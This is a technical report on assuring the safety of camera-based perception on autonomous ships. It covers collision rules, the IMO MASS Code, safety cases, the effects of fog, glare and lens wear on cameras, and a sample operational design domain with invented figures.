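# Assuring the safety of camera-based perception on autonomous ships in fog, glare, sensor wear and unfamiliar ports

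## What an autonomous ship must see, and what has to be shown

An autonomous ship can carry out some of its functions without human action. The function considered here is navigation, which means keeping a lookout, judging whether another vessel poses a risk of collision, and changing course or speed in time. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls such a ship a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a MASS as a ship that "to a varying degree" can operate independently of human interaction.

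Marine Link's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that four companies agreed in June 2026 to study a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only on deep-sea passages under defined low-risk conditions. Small autonomous ferries, by contrast, work close to quays, among kayaks and leisure boats. Both kinds of ship need a perception system to replace the eyes of the officer on watch. This system consists of the sensors and software that detect, classify, locate and track what surrounds the ship. A second piece of software, the collision avoidance system, uses this output to choose course and speed.

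### From a kayak to a change of course

A kayak can come out from behind a pier just after a small autonomous ferry has left its quay. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) treats this as a typical hazard, because a kayak turns quickly and can enter the ferry's path at short range.

A learned object detector (a neural network trained on labelled pictures) marks the rectangle of pixels in the camera image that contains the kayak. Marking the rectangle is called detection, and labelling it "kayak" is called classification. Most detectors do both at once and give each result a confidence score. The software discards any result that scores below a set threshold. A higher threshold reduces reports of objects that do not exist, but it also makes the system miss more real ones.

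The ferry must then locate the kayak. The kayak's horizontal position in the image gives its bearing, but a single image does not record distance. One way to estimate distance is to measure how far below the horizon the kayak sits. For a camera five metres above the water, a kayak 200 metres away lies 1.43 degrees below the horizontal, and one 250 metres away lies 1.15 degrees below. At that range, an error of 0.3 degrees in the ferry's measured pitch changes the estimated distance by about 50 metres, which is one reason to take the distance from another sensor where possible.

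Tracking links the detections in successive images into one moving object and estimates its course and speed. Fusion then combines the track with data from other sensors. The system in *NavEYE* (2026), for example, first matches radar echoes to the position reports that ships broadcast by radio, then matches the combined tracks to the detection rectangles in the camera image. A kayak broadcasts nothing and may return only a weak radar echo, so the camera may be the only sensor that detects it.

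The collision avoidance system needs to know how close the two craft will come if neither turns. Let **r** be the kayak's position relative to the ferry and **v** its velocity relative to the ferry. Then

time to closest point = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

closest distance (DCPA) = |**r** + **v** × time to closest point|

Suppose the ferry is heading north at 3 metres per second, and a kayak 200 metres ahead and 80 metres to the right is paddling west at 1.2 metres per second. The formulas give a closest distance of zero after 67 seconds, which means a collision. If the tracker underestimates the kayak's speed as 0.6 metres per second, the same formulas give a closest distance of 39 metres, and the ferry may well carry on. That manoeuvre would be wrong even though the system had detected, labelled and located the kayak correctly.

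A sensible design choice can also cause errors. Trackers usually mask out land so that quays and buildings do not fill the display with false objects. *Near-Shore Mapping* explains that this masking can leave a moored boat undetected after it starts to move, until it is well clear of its berth. By then it may be in the ferry's way.

### Why the camera is hard to do without

*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the sensors that autonomous ships carry. Visible-light cameras give detailed colour images over medium distances. Thermal cameras record the heat that objects emit, so they work at night, but at a coarser resolution, usually 640 by 512 pixels. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and bearing of whatever reflects them, over long ranges and in most weather. Lidar does the same with laser light,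 to within about two centimetres but over short to medium ranges. Through the automatic identification system (AIS), ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. Ships carry several of these sensors mainly because fog, rain and glare weaken each one differently.

Radar and AIS already serve crewed ships well, and it is fair to ask why an autonomous ship should depend on cameras at all. One answer is that AIS covers only vessels that carry a transmitter and leave it switched on. Radar has trouble with small things. By the figures Liu and colleagues give, marine radars separate objects in bearing only if they lie between half a degree and about two degrees apart, and at one nautical mile a single degree spans 32 metres. A swimmer's head offers very little for radio waves to reflect from. Margat and Stadermann (2024), in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned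 Vessels*, report that the French classification society Bureau Veritas expects an autonomous ship's sensors to detect a life raft or a person in the water at up to several hundred metres. (Classification societies are private bodies that write technical rules for ships and check ships against them.)

Cameras can also identify a ship's navigation lights by colour, which radar and thermal cameras do not record. At night a ship shows a red light to port, a green light to starboard and a white light astern, each over a fixed arc, so an observer can tell from the colours which way it is heading. According to Margat and Stadermann, the Norwegian classification society DNV requires autonomous vessels to recognise these lights. Cameras also help with berthing, over the last stretch to the quay. Liu and colleagues attribute the wide use of cameras to their low price and ease of installation.

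An autonomous ship still needs onboard perception even if it sends its camera images ashore for a person to watch. Margat and Stadermann calculate that recognising objects five kilometres away takes an all-round image of more than 100 megapixels, and that smooth video at that resolution needs about 150 megabits per second. They judged in 2024 that no satellite link or medium-range radio cell could carry it. A shore operator would also steer with a delay.

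### Rules written for a human lookout

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG) date from 1972 and apply to every vessel on the high seas and connected waters. IMO's *COLREG* summarises the 41 rules. Three of them directly concern perception, and their wording below follows the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*.

Rule 5 requires a ship to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", good enough to fully appraise the risk of collision.

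Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the ship can take effective action and stop within a distance that suits the conditions. The first factor it lists is visibility. Ships with radar must also take into account that it may not detect small vessels, ice and other floating objects at an adequate range.

Rule 19 covers ships that are not in sight of one another in or near restricted visibility. The term includes fog, mist, falling snow, heavy rainstorms and sandstorms, but the rules don't define it by a distance. Ships must have their engines ready for immediate manoeuvre. A ship that detects another by radar alone must work out whether a close-quarters situation is developing and, if so, act in ample time. As far as possible, it must not turn to port for a vessel forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel. A ship that hears a fog signal ahead must slow to the minimum speed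 at which it can hold its course, unless it has ruled out a collision risk.

Margat and Stadermann find that most legal writers think a camera can keep a lookout "by sight". Some of these writers would read the existing words of Rule 5 broadly, while others would amend the rule.

Vessels are "in sight" only when one can be observed visually from the other, and this decides which rules apply. In clear weather, when two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way and the other holds its course and speed. Under Rule 19, neither vessel has the right to hold on. Marine Link's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) notes that U.S. courts have accepted only observation by the human eye as putting vessels "in sight", and leaves open whether detection by an infrared camera would count.

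An autonomous ship's thermal camera may detect a freighter to port through mist too thick for a human to see through. If the software treats the freighter as in sight, the ship holds its course. But the freighter's officers, who have only a radar echo, are following Rule 19 and expect both ships to take avoiding action. The cautious design applies Rule 19 whenever a human could not see the other vessel, but the system then has to estimate visibility as well as detect ships.

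The other difficulty is that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard quantitative definition, as *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out. Software needs one, so engineers have to choose it. For example, Rule 14 applies to a vessel "ahead or nearly ahead", and *Staying on Spec* (2026), a study of monitoring whether a ship keeps to the rules, defines this as a sector of 10 degrees either side of the bow. That is a reasonable interpretation, but an officer on another ship may interpret the rule differently. A ship at 11 degrees falls outside the sector, yet the officer on its bridge may already be turning to starboard, because Rule 14 requires ships to assume a head-on meeting when in doubt. The regulations also rely on "good seamanship", for which Margat and Stadermann found no universally accepted definition.

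### The MASS Code

IMO has left these rules unchanged and asked that autonomous ships follow them. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), with effect from 1 July 2026. The Code is not mandatory and supplements the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. It applies only to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), though IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. It does not cover passenger ferries, which are used in a good deal of the research.

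According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory code is due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes 2032 as the earliest date for entry into force and adds that the committee accepted that the timetable may need to be reconsidered.

The Code is goal-based, so it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves the method open. An autonomous navigation system should "maintain adequate situational awareness" and have a means to act in accordance with COLREG. The navigation chapter gives no detection range or tolerable rate of missed objects. The general standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", which nobody has quantified either. Conventional ships are also an imperfect standard. The 2025 review on automation transparency cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions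 in which breaches of COLREG were the largest contributing factor.

What the Code does supply is a vocabulary for limits. Four of its terms matter for perception:

- The **operational envelope** is the description of what the whole ship can and cannot do.
- An **operational design domain** (ODD) is the range of conditions in which one system can operate as intended. It covers external conditions such as weather and geography, and internal ones such as a failed component.
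- A **degraded state** is a departure from normal operation or condition that could lead to a fallback state.
- A **fallback state** is a predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its operational envelope.

Fog, for example, can reduce visibility below the limit in the camera system's design domain. If the ship can still navigate safely on radar at a lower speed, and its operational envelope provides for that, it is in a degraded state and may continue. If it cannot, it must enter a fallback state, which might mean stopping and holding position. This depends on the camera system being able to detect when it has left its design domain, an ability the Code calls for.

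### Broken, or working and not good enough

In the Code's terms, a camera with a dead image chip has a fault, an abnormal condition that can cause an item to fail. The result is a failure, the loss of the camera's ability to perform its function. Engineers have long dealt with such events by estimating how often parts fail and installing spares.

A camera system can miss a kayak in thick fog even when the lens is clean, the electronics meet their specification and the detector runs as its developers trained it. A condition that causes such a miss, such as fog, low sun on water or a type of boat absent from the training data, is called a triggering condition. IMO's definition of an unsafe state covers this case because it includes a system "exceeding capabilities" as well as one with faults. A spare camera of the same type does not help, since the same fog surrounds both. For this reason,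 the Code's chapter on risk assessment calls for designers to consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, as well as single failures. Salt and ageing fall somewhere between faults and triggering conditions, because the camera still works but less well than the one the developers tested.

### Claim, evidence, argument

Since the Code sets goals without numbers, someone has to argue that a particular ship meets them. This is usually done with an assurance case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) quotes an international standard that describes an assurance case as an auditable document that gives a convincing argument for a claim in a given context, based on tangible evidence. If the claim is about safety, engineers call the document a safety case. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) recounts that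 interest in the method grew sharply after the explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The public inquiry called for a safety case that the operator would update regularly and after any major change.

For the ferry, with invented figures, a very small one might read:

The claim is that in fog with visibility of at least 500 metres, the ferry stops before it reaches a kayak in its path. The evidence is 200 trial approaches in such fog, in which the perception system reported the kayak at 150 metres or more every time and the ferry stopped within 60 metres. The argument is that 150 metres leaves enough room to react and stop, and that the trials resemble the fog, kayaks and water the ferry will meet in service.

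The evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if the approaches were independent, 200 without a miss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 1.5%. Most of the risk, though, is in the last line. If all the trials used one bright yellow kayak on flat water, the second half of the argument is false, and the 200 successes are weak evidence that the system would detect a grey kayak in choppy water. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who both work for DNV, insist that the case should state explicitly why a method can be trusted in the circumstances, because without that reason the validity of the conclusion "remains undefined".

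The developer, or whoever else applies for approval (the "submitter" in the Code), builds the safety argument and produces the evidence. A classification society checks the argument against its own rules. DNV's rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships have been in effect since January 2025, according to its *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*. Ready-made patterns for safety arguments are still in development. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* announces a four-year, £750,000 project with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York to produce them for AI-based navigation.

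The flag state, the country that registers the ship, accepts or rejects the argument. It agrees the evaluation criteria with the submitter and either issues the safety certificate or authorises a recognised organisation, usually a classification society, to do so. The society may then be both checking the case against its own rules and signing the certificate. If the ship moves to another flag, the certificate lapses and the new flag state must decide for itself whether to accept the argument.

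## Stating the operating conditions in measurable terms

The ferry's safety claim applied in fog with visibility of at least 500 metres. Testing that claim, or holding a ship to it, requires a way to measure visibility and an account of how fog that limits visibility to 500 metres affects a camera image. Glare, darkness and salt on the lens also need to be measured and their effects on the image described, but mariners usually describe these conditions in words and have few numbers for them.

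### What fog does to an image

Fog droplets scatter light from an object out of the camera's line of sight, and they scatter daylight into it. Liu and colleagues put both effects into one formula, the hazy-image model:

g = f·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here f is the brightness of a point in clear air, g is the brightness the camera records, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of the point's light that remains after travelling the distance d to the camera. The extinction coefficient β rises with the density of the fog. As d increases, t falls from nearly 1, where the image shows the object, towards 0, where it shows only fog.

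A detector depends on the difference between an object and its background. If both lie at about the same distance, subtracting one from the other gives

g(object) − g = t × [f(object) − f]

The A terms cancel, so fog multiplies every difference in the scene by t.

Meteorological visibility, V, expresses β as a distance. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, defines it as the length of air that reduces a light beam to 5% of its strength. At that distance, a black object against the horizon sky also keeps 5% of its contrast. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3.0/β.

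The 5% threshold is a convention. IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry from the international body for marine aids to navigation, gives 5% for practical observation and 2% for ideal conditions. At 2%, the formula becomes 3.9/β. A design domain that specifies "1,000 metres" without naming the threshold could therefore mean either of two fogs, one 30% denser than the other.

With visibility of 1 km at the 5% threshold, β is about 0.003 per metre. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, and if they follow brightness in equal steps, the differences come out like this:

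| Distance | t | Black object on white | Object with 20% of that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.55 | 140 levels | 28 levels |
| 500 m | 0.22 | 57 levels | 11 levels |
| 1,000 m | 0.05 | 13 levels | 2.5 levels |
| 1,852 m (one nautical mile) | 0.004 | 1 level | 0.2 levels |

At one nautical mile, even an object with full contrast differs from the fog by only one grey level. A camera with finer grey levels helps little because of noise. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons per exposure varies randomly by about 100 electrons from frame to frame, or 1% of its value, which is larger than the 0.4% difference to be detected. Software can average away some of this noise for a large ship, but a small buoy fills too few pixels.

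Noise also limits what dehazing software can do. Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* that dehazing could raise the visible distance from under 1,000 metres to over 2,000 and let authorities relax traffic restrictions. But recovering f from the formula means dividing by t, which magnifies noise along with the picture. The noise grows fivefold at t = 0.2, which a detector may tolerate, but 250-fold at t = 0.004.

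Detection range also differs from visibility because it depends on the object's contrast and size. In the ferry example, visibility is 500 metres and the kayak is 150 metres away, so 41% of its contrast remains (t = 0.41). A bright yellow kayak with 60% contrast against the water would appear with 24%, well above the threshold that defines visibility. A grey one with 10% contrast would appear with 4%, which is below that threshold even though the kayak is at less than a third of the visibility distance. WMO has observers judge visibility by objects at least half a degree across, since smaller ones disappear at shorter distances. A four-metre kayak seen side-on is smaller than that beyond about 460 metres.

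A transmissometer measures β from how much of a beam survives a fixed path, and a scatter sensor measures it from how much light the droplets in a small volume of air deflect. The scatter sensor is compact and suits a ship better. Both measure β at one place, so the reading holds along the line of sight only if the air is the same throughout. Sea fog often lies in banks, so a sensor on a ship in clear air can read 5 km when there is a bank 300 metres ahead. For general weather reports, the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* has observers report the lowest value when visibility differs by direction. A ship could sensibly do the same by using the lower of its own reading and the port's.

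### Thermal cameras in fog

Thermal cameras, which makers and researchers often describe as the remedy for fog, help only when the droplets are small enough. Common thermal cameras detect wavelengths of 8 to 12 micrometres, while visible light spans 0.4 to 0.75. Light scatters little from droplets much smaller than its wavelength, but once the droplets are large enough, fog weakens thermal and visible light about equally.

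*Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives mean droplet diameters for the two fogs in a French test chamber: 2 micrometres for radiation fog, which in nature forms as the ground cools at night, and 6 micrometres for advection fog. Advection fog, which forms when warm moist air drifts over colder water, is the usual kind at sea and the less favourable of the two for thermal cameras. These cameras therefore face it more often at sea than on land.

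The most optimistic claim is in *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018), which concludes from a calculation that even very dense fog hardly affects thermal infrared. The paper also notes that condensation on the lens does affect it, because thermal infrared cannot pass far through liquid water.

*Automotive sensing* (Judd, Thornton and Richards, 2019) compared cameras in a fog chamber and found, qualitatively, that light to moderate fog degraded long-wave thermal images much less than visible ones. *Optical sensing during low visibility conditions* (Steinvall, Svedbrand and Svensson, 2019) tested cameras outdoors using contrast boards 0.5, 1 and 2 km away, some of the time with the boards heated. Long wavelengths penetrated haze and small-droplet fog better, but wavelength made little difference in dense fog, rain and snow.

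FLIR's *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Fog and Rain?* uses a model by researchers at the German Aerospace Center to estimate how far thermal cameras can detect objects in fog. In fog with a visual range of 610 metres, a long-wave thermal camera detects objects about four times as far away as the naked eye can. At a visual range of 305 metres or less, there is virtually no difference. Maritime air gives the shortest ranges in every climate modelled. FLIR sells thermal cameras, which makes its admission that they lose their advantage in dense fog somewhat more credible. The ferry's limit of 500 metres falls between 610 and 305, the range over which the advantage is lost, and the model doesn't show how much of it remains at 500.

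The same model assumes an object 10 °C warmer or cooler than its background and a camera that can detect a difference of 0.15 °C, so the signal can fall by a factor of 67 before the camera loses the object. If the difference is only 2 °C, the factor is 13, and the range shrinks by almost 40%, assuming fog weakens the signal exponentially with distance. A paddler is warm, but an empty boat that has been in the water all night may differ from its background by less than 2 °C.

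Data on how well thermal cameras perform in fog are still limited. *An AI-Assisted Multispectral Thermal Monitoring System for Maritime Safety* (2026) describes thermal cameras at the Portuguese port of Nazaré, with over 48,000 labelled images. On the test images, the detector found 98.6% of fishing boats but only 58.4% of people. The cameras kept working in dense fog and heavy rain, but the team did not score those images separately. *Active and passive long-wave infrared resolution degradation in realistic fog conditions*, a presentation on tests at Sandia, notes that few experiments have measured how much detail thermal images lose in fog.

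People sometimes cite results from near-infrared cameras as if they came from thermal cameras, which are different instruments. *Maritime situational awareness using adaptive multi-sensor management under hazy conditions* (Prasad, Prasath and colleagues, 2017) shows a scene from Singapore, with visibility of about 5 km, in which near infrared reveals ships that the visible image does not. The haze was smoke, whose particles are far smaller than fog droplets, so the result is weak evidence of how near infrared performs in fog.

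### Low sun, darkness and harbour lights

Glare depends on geometry that a ship can calculate in advance. When the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, calm water reflects it at 10 degrees below. For a camera five metres above the water, the reflection is a bright patch 28 metres away. Waves stretch the patch, because tilting a reflecting surface turns the reflected ray by twice the tilt. A wave face tilted by 4.3 degrees can put the sun's reflection 1.43 degrees below the horizontal, where this camera sees a kayak 200 metres away. In a light chop, the glitter can reach the horizon.

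Glare degrades the image in three ways. First, pixels saturate. An 8-bit pixel cannot record a value above 255, so a pale kayak and the glittering water behind it both come out white, with no difference between them. A shorter exposure prevents this but turns the shaded side of the quay black. Second, light bounces between the lens surfaces and forms bright spots, known as lens flare, which a detector may report as objects. Third, stray light inside the lens spreads over the whole picture and reduces contrast. If the water has a brightness of 100 and a kayak 60, the contrast is 40%. Stray light that adds 300 to both raises them to 400 and 360, and the contrast drops to 10%.

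Thermal cameras largely avoid glare from reflected light. *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026), which pairs infrared with visible images of the sea, describes infrared as less sensitive to reflected light and steadier under strong reflections.

How often low sun causes problems depends on the place and the season. The Finnish Geospatial Research Institute's *Enabling Harbor to Harbor Autonomous Situational Awareness in Sea Ice Conditions* (2023) describes northern winters as having either no light or a very low sun, with reflections and extreme contrasts. A glare limit can use the sun's height and its angle from the camera's axis, both calculated from the time and the ship's position and heading. The share of saturated pixels in the sector ahead then shows whether cloud has removed the glare.

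In darkness a camera needs either more amplification, which adds noise, or a longer exposure, which blurs the image. If a camera spreads 60 degrees over 1,920 pixels, each pixel covers about 0.03 degrees. If the ship pitches at 3 degrees per second during a tenth-of-a-second exposure, the image smears across about 10 pixels. A seated paddler who rises 0.8 metres above the water is about 7 pixels tall at 200 metres, which is less than the length of the smear.

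Lights behave differently from dark objects, and the meteorological visibility does not directly tell how far off a light can be seen. WMO gives Allard's law for the light that reaches the eye from a small lamp:

E = I · exp(−βx) / x²

where I is the lamp's intensity and x its distance. In 1 km visibility, an observer who can just notice 0.0000002 lux sees a 100-candela lamp at about 1.7 km. If a brightly lit quay raises that threshold a hundredfold, the distance falls to about 740 metres. A port approach at night therefore needs a limit on background light, or at least a list of the bearings on which quay lights stand behind the traffic.

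A ship's own lights can worsen visibility. The Finnish institute notes that the powerful floodlights used in ice at night also light up falling snow, and it expects infrared cameras to help. Its researchers did not test this because they collected their images in clear daylight. A public competition described in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) tests detectors on thermal images, with night and low visibility in mind. Its dataset has 1,258 thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters.

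### Rain, a dirty lens and slow wear

Rain adds bright streaks to an image, and snow covers parts of it. Liu and colleagues model rain as an added layer and snow as a mask. Neither behaves like fog, and WMO advises more care with visibility figures when rain or snow is the cause. For rain, a limit in millimetres per hour is better than one based on visibility. According to FLIR, the performance of thermal cameras in rain also drops sharply at ranges between 100 and 500 metres. Heavy rain can bring a hull and the sea closer to the same temperature, which the Nazaré team calls thermal washout.

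*Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports a test with a single water drop on the lens, in front of a pedestrian. Drops of about 2 millimetres badly blurred the visible camera's image, while the thermal detector's confidence did not change with drop size. This is probably because a drop bends visible light like a small extra lens but blocks thermal radiation over only a small part of the opening. Condensation covers the whole opening, so the single-drop result does not show that a thermal camera would work through it. The test was also done on a car, with fresh water. Sea spray leaves salt when it dries, which scatters light across the picture much as stray sunlight does, and rain may not fall for days to wash it off.

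The ship can measure the state of the lens without identifying what is on it. A black-and-white mark painted on the foredeck has known contrast and edges. If the camera, in comparable light, records 80% of the contrast it recorded when clean, the lens and its dirt account for the missing 20%.

Sensor wear is gradual, and its limits can mostly be stated as angles and pixel counts. Vibration can turn a camera on its bracket, and a tilt causes the same errors in estimated distance as an error in the ship's measured pitch. Dead pixels are harmless in the image of a large object but can matter in that of a distant one, since a four-metre boat at 1 km is only about 7 pixels long. Thermal cameras drift as the temperature of their housing changes, and most correct this by briefly closing a shutter, which blocks their view of the scene.

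Weather can also bend the line of sight. *Investigations on the IR-range performance under different atmospheric conditions* (2005) reports that the visible horizon is closer than the geometric one when the air is colder than the sea, and farther away when the air is warmer. This affects any system that uses the horizon to measure distance.

### The sensors side by side

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and on the way back, so it reduces the return from an object at range R by a factor of exp(−2βR), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient. In 1 km visibility, the return from an object 500 metres away is only 5% of what it would be in clear air. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a simulated driving dataset, also models the light that the droplets scatter back to the sensor. When that light is stronger than the echo from the object, the lidar reports a nearer point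 where there is only fog.

Radar waves are far longer than fog droplets are wide. Panwar and colleagues put the droplets at 1 to 40 micrometres and the wavelength of car radar at about 4 millimetres, and treat the signal loss in fog as negligible. Marine radar has even longer wavelengths, about 3 centimetres for X-band and 10 for S-band, so fog should weaken it even less. Liu and colleagues write that X-band "will fail in poor visibility conditions", but their comparison lists rain, snow, waves and other radars as its sources of interference, not fog. That list is consistent with the physics, because raindrops are a hundred times larger than fog droplets and weaken X-band more than S-band.

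| Condition | Visible camera | Thermal camera | Lidar | X-band radar | S-band radar | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls with exp(−βd) | Longer range in haze and thin fog, little or no gain in dense fog | Signal falls with exp(−2βR); false points from droplets | Hardly affected | Hardly affected | Hardly affected |
| Low sun on water | Saturation, flare, lost contrast | Much less affected | Sunlight and water reflections interfere | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
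| Darkness, harbour lights | Noise and blur; quay lights hide ships' lights | Works in the dark; hot backgrounds interfere | Works in the dark | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Rain, snow, spray | Streaks and hidden areas | Range drops in heavy rain | Weaker signal, false points | Weaker signal, clutter | Less loss, but coarser picture | Largely unaffected |
| Salt, drops, condensation | Blur and stray light | Tolerates single drops, not a film of water | Weaker signal through a dirty window | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
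| Slow wear | Misalignment, dead pixels | Misalignment, temperature drift | Misalignment | Bearing error | Bearing error | Position errors on the sending ship |

AIS and the two radars are the sensors most likely to miss a kayak or a swimmer, although they look strongest in this table. The sensors in the first three columns are the useful ones for detecting the small objects that matter most near a quay, but fog weakens all three.

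### What the MASS Code expects

Under section 8.3 of IMO's MASS Code, the ship as a whole should have a clearly defined operational envelope. This covers the ship's functions and states, the area of operation with its traffic and radio coverage, the environmental limits, the limits of each mode of operation, and the division of tasks between people and systems. It also includes the design domains of all relevant systems. The envelope has to apply in both normal operation and every reasonably foreseeable degraded state.

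Each design domain should be based on a risk assessment. Its documents should state the conditions and limits within which the system operates safely, the foreseeable malfunctions, the extent of human involvement, and what has to be in place before anyone switches the system on. They should also cover external and internal conditions, such as maximum wind speed and wave height. According to the software chapter, software should have its own explicit domain. Under the chapter on alerts, the crew or shore operators should get a warning when a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its domain.

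That last phrase has a practical consequence. A single limit cannot warn of its own approach, so each parameter needs a second, earlier value.

An annex suggests setting limits on wind, sea state, visibility, water depth, day or night operation, current and traffic density. The traffic limit is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, and IMO leaves X to the designer. The annex does not mention the angle of the sun or the condition of the lens, but both belong in a camera's domain because the Code's definition includes degraded components and relevant environmental conditions.

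Defining the domain is somewhat circular, because the domain should follow from the risk assessment, which itself considers the envelope that contains the domain. In practice, a team drafts a domain, looks for hazards in it and revises its limits.

### A sample design domain

The following draft is for the camera system of a small cargo ship that enters port at 6 knots. The numbers are invented, and a real team would have to justify each one. Visibility at least has a reference point in Feng and colleagues' list of traffic restrictions: navigation nearly stops below 200 metres, is strictly restricted below 500, restricted below 1,000 and slightly restricted below 2,000.

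| Parameter | Limit | Early warning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility by day (5% threshold) | At least 1,000 m | 1,500 m | Scatter sensor on board and port sensors; the lowest reading counts |
| Visibility at night | At least 2,000 m | 3,000 m | The same |
| Low sun | Not between 0 and 15° high and within 25° of the camera axis, unless under 1% of pixels ahead are saturated | 10 minutes before | Almanac, position, heading; pixel count |
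| Rain | At most 4 mm per hour; no snow | 2 mm per hour | Rain sensor |
| Wave height | At most 1 m | 0.8 m | Port buoy; ship's motion sensor |
| Lens | At least 80% of clean contrast | 90% | Painted mark on the foredeck |
| Camera alignment | Within 0.1° | 0.07° | Horizon and charted landmarks |
| Air minus sea temperature | Between −5 and +5 °C | ±4 °C | Two thermometers |
| Traffic | At most 8 vessels within 2 nautical miles | 6 | Radar, AIS, port traffic service |
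| Area | The charted fairway from the outer buoy to the berth | 200 m from the edge | Satellite position and chart |

The limit has to allow for instrument error. If the visibility sensor can read 20% high, the ship must treat a reading of 1,200 metres as the limit to be sure that visibility is at least 1,000 metres. The error in the traffic count is worse, because the sensors undercount small vessels.

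Limits on single parameters also let through combinations that defeat the camera. An object with 30% contrast, seen at 600 metres in 1,500 metres of visibility, keeps 9%. Stray light on a salty lens may halve that to 4.5%, below the 5% mark. By day the ship would have been inside its fog limit, and a lens check made in flat light might have passed as well. One remedy is to limit the product:

remaining contrast = contrast in clear air × exp(−βd) × share that the lens preserves

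and to require, say, 5% for the least conspicuous object the system must detect at the distance where it must detect it.

The product only works while the formula for fog does. According to WMO, the contrast law behind it assumes even lighting along the whole line of sight. Low sun behind fog breaks that assumption, because the fog glows more strongly towards the sun. So do floodlights at night, which light the droplets nearest the ship. The sample domain would need explicit rules for such cases:

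- In visibility below 3,000 metres at night, the ship switches off floodlights that shine into a camera's view and slows to 4 knots.
- In visibility below 2,000 metres by day, the low-sun limit widens from 25 to 45 degrees.
- Rain above 2 mm per hour at night puts the camera system outside its domain.

Liu and colleagues model mixed conditions by applying darkness, then rain or snow, then haze to the same image. This method is useful for making test images, but someone still has to check the combined effect against real rainy nights.

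### A wide domain or a narrow one

Every condition inside the domain needs evidence. Showing a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 independent approaches without a miss, by the same arithmetic used for the ferry's 200 trials. Six parameters at three levels each make 729 combinations, and 300 approaches in each would total 218,700. No one will run that many, so a developer with a wide domain has to argue that results from some combinations apply to others. Fog makes this harder because nobody can schedule it. Panwar and colleagues point out that in real driving data, fog comes mixed with changes in light and traffic, and researchers can record its density but can't control it.

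A narrower operating domain makes safety easier to prove, but the ship spends more time outside it. Suppose a port has visibility below 1 km in 3% of hours, troublesome sun glare in 5%, heavy rain or snow in 4% and high waves in 6%. If these never overlap, the ship is outside its domain for 18% of the year, or about 66 days. Raising the minimum visibility to 2 km might add another 11 days.

Excluding some conditions saves more testing, relative to the service lost, than excluding others. Fog at night may account for 1% of hours, about 88 a year, and collecting convincing trials in it would take many seasons, so excluding it saves a great deal of testing for a small loss of service. Low sun, by contrast, is frequent, predictable and easy to film, so it makes sense to test it thoroughly and include as much of it as possible in the operating conditions.

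A ship can still meet conditions that its domain excludes, however. Fog can form when the ship is already two miles from its berth, which at 6 knots is 20 minutes away. The narrower the domain, the more the safety argument depends on forecasts, on detecting in time that the ship has passed a limit, and on what the ship does next. Stopping in a fairway in fog is dangerous because other ships then have to detect the stopped ship by radar. IMO expects that being in a fallback state should not create an intolerable risk, and a ship that stops on 66 days a year has to meet that expectation every time.

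Most designs will probably have a narrow domain for the camera and a wider envelope for the ship, which continues in a degraded state when the camera can't be used, moving more slowly and relying on radar. This works for traffic that radar can detect. The wider envelope is much easier to justify if the port closes its fairway to kayaks and other small craft in fog. Without such a rule, or another sensor shown to detect a kayak in fog, the camera's visibility limit has to apply to the whole ship.

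## Identifying the hazards that conditions, wear and unfamiliar objects create

The draft design domain for the small cargo ship sets limits for fog, low sun, rain and a dirty lens. To justify those limits, the designers have to know what can go wrong within and beyond them. The MASS Code covers this work in chapter 7, on risk assessment.

Besides fire, cyber incidents and component damage, IMO expects the assessment to consider random, systematic and systemic hazards. The Code doesn't define random hazards, but engineers usually use the term for parts that fail unpredictably, such as an image chip. A systematic failure results from inadequate work processes. If a team labels thousands of training images and none shows a kayak from the front, every copy of the detector has the same weakness. A systemic failure comes from how the parts work together. For example, the detector's specification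 may allow it to lose a kayak for two seconds in a patch of fog, while the tracker's specification allows it to delete any object that goes undetected for one second. The tracker can then delete the kayak even though both parts meet their specifications.

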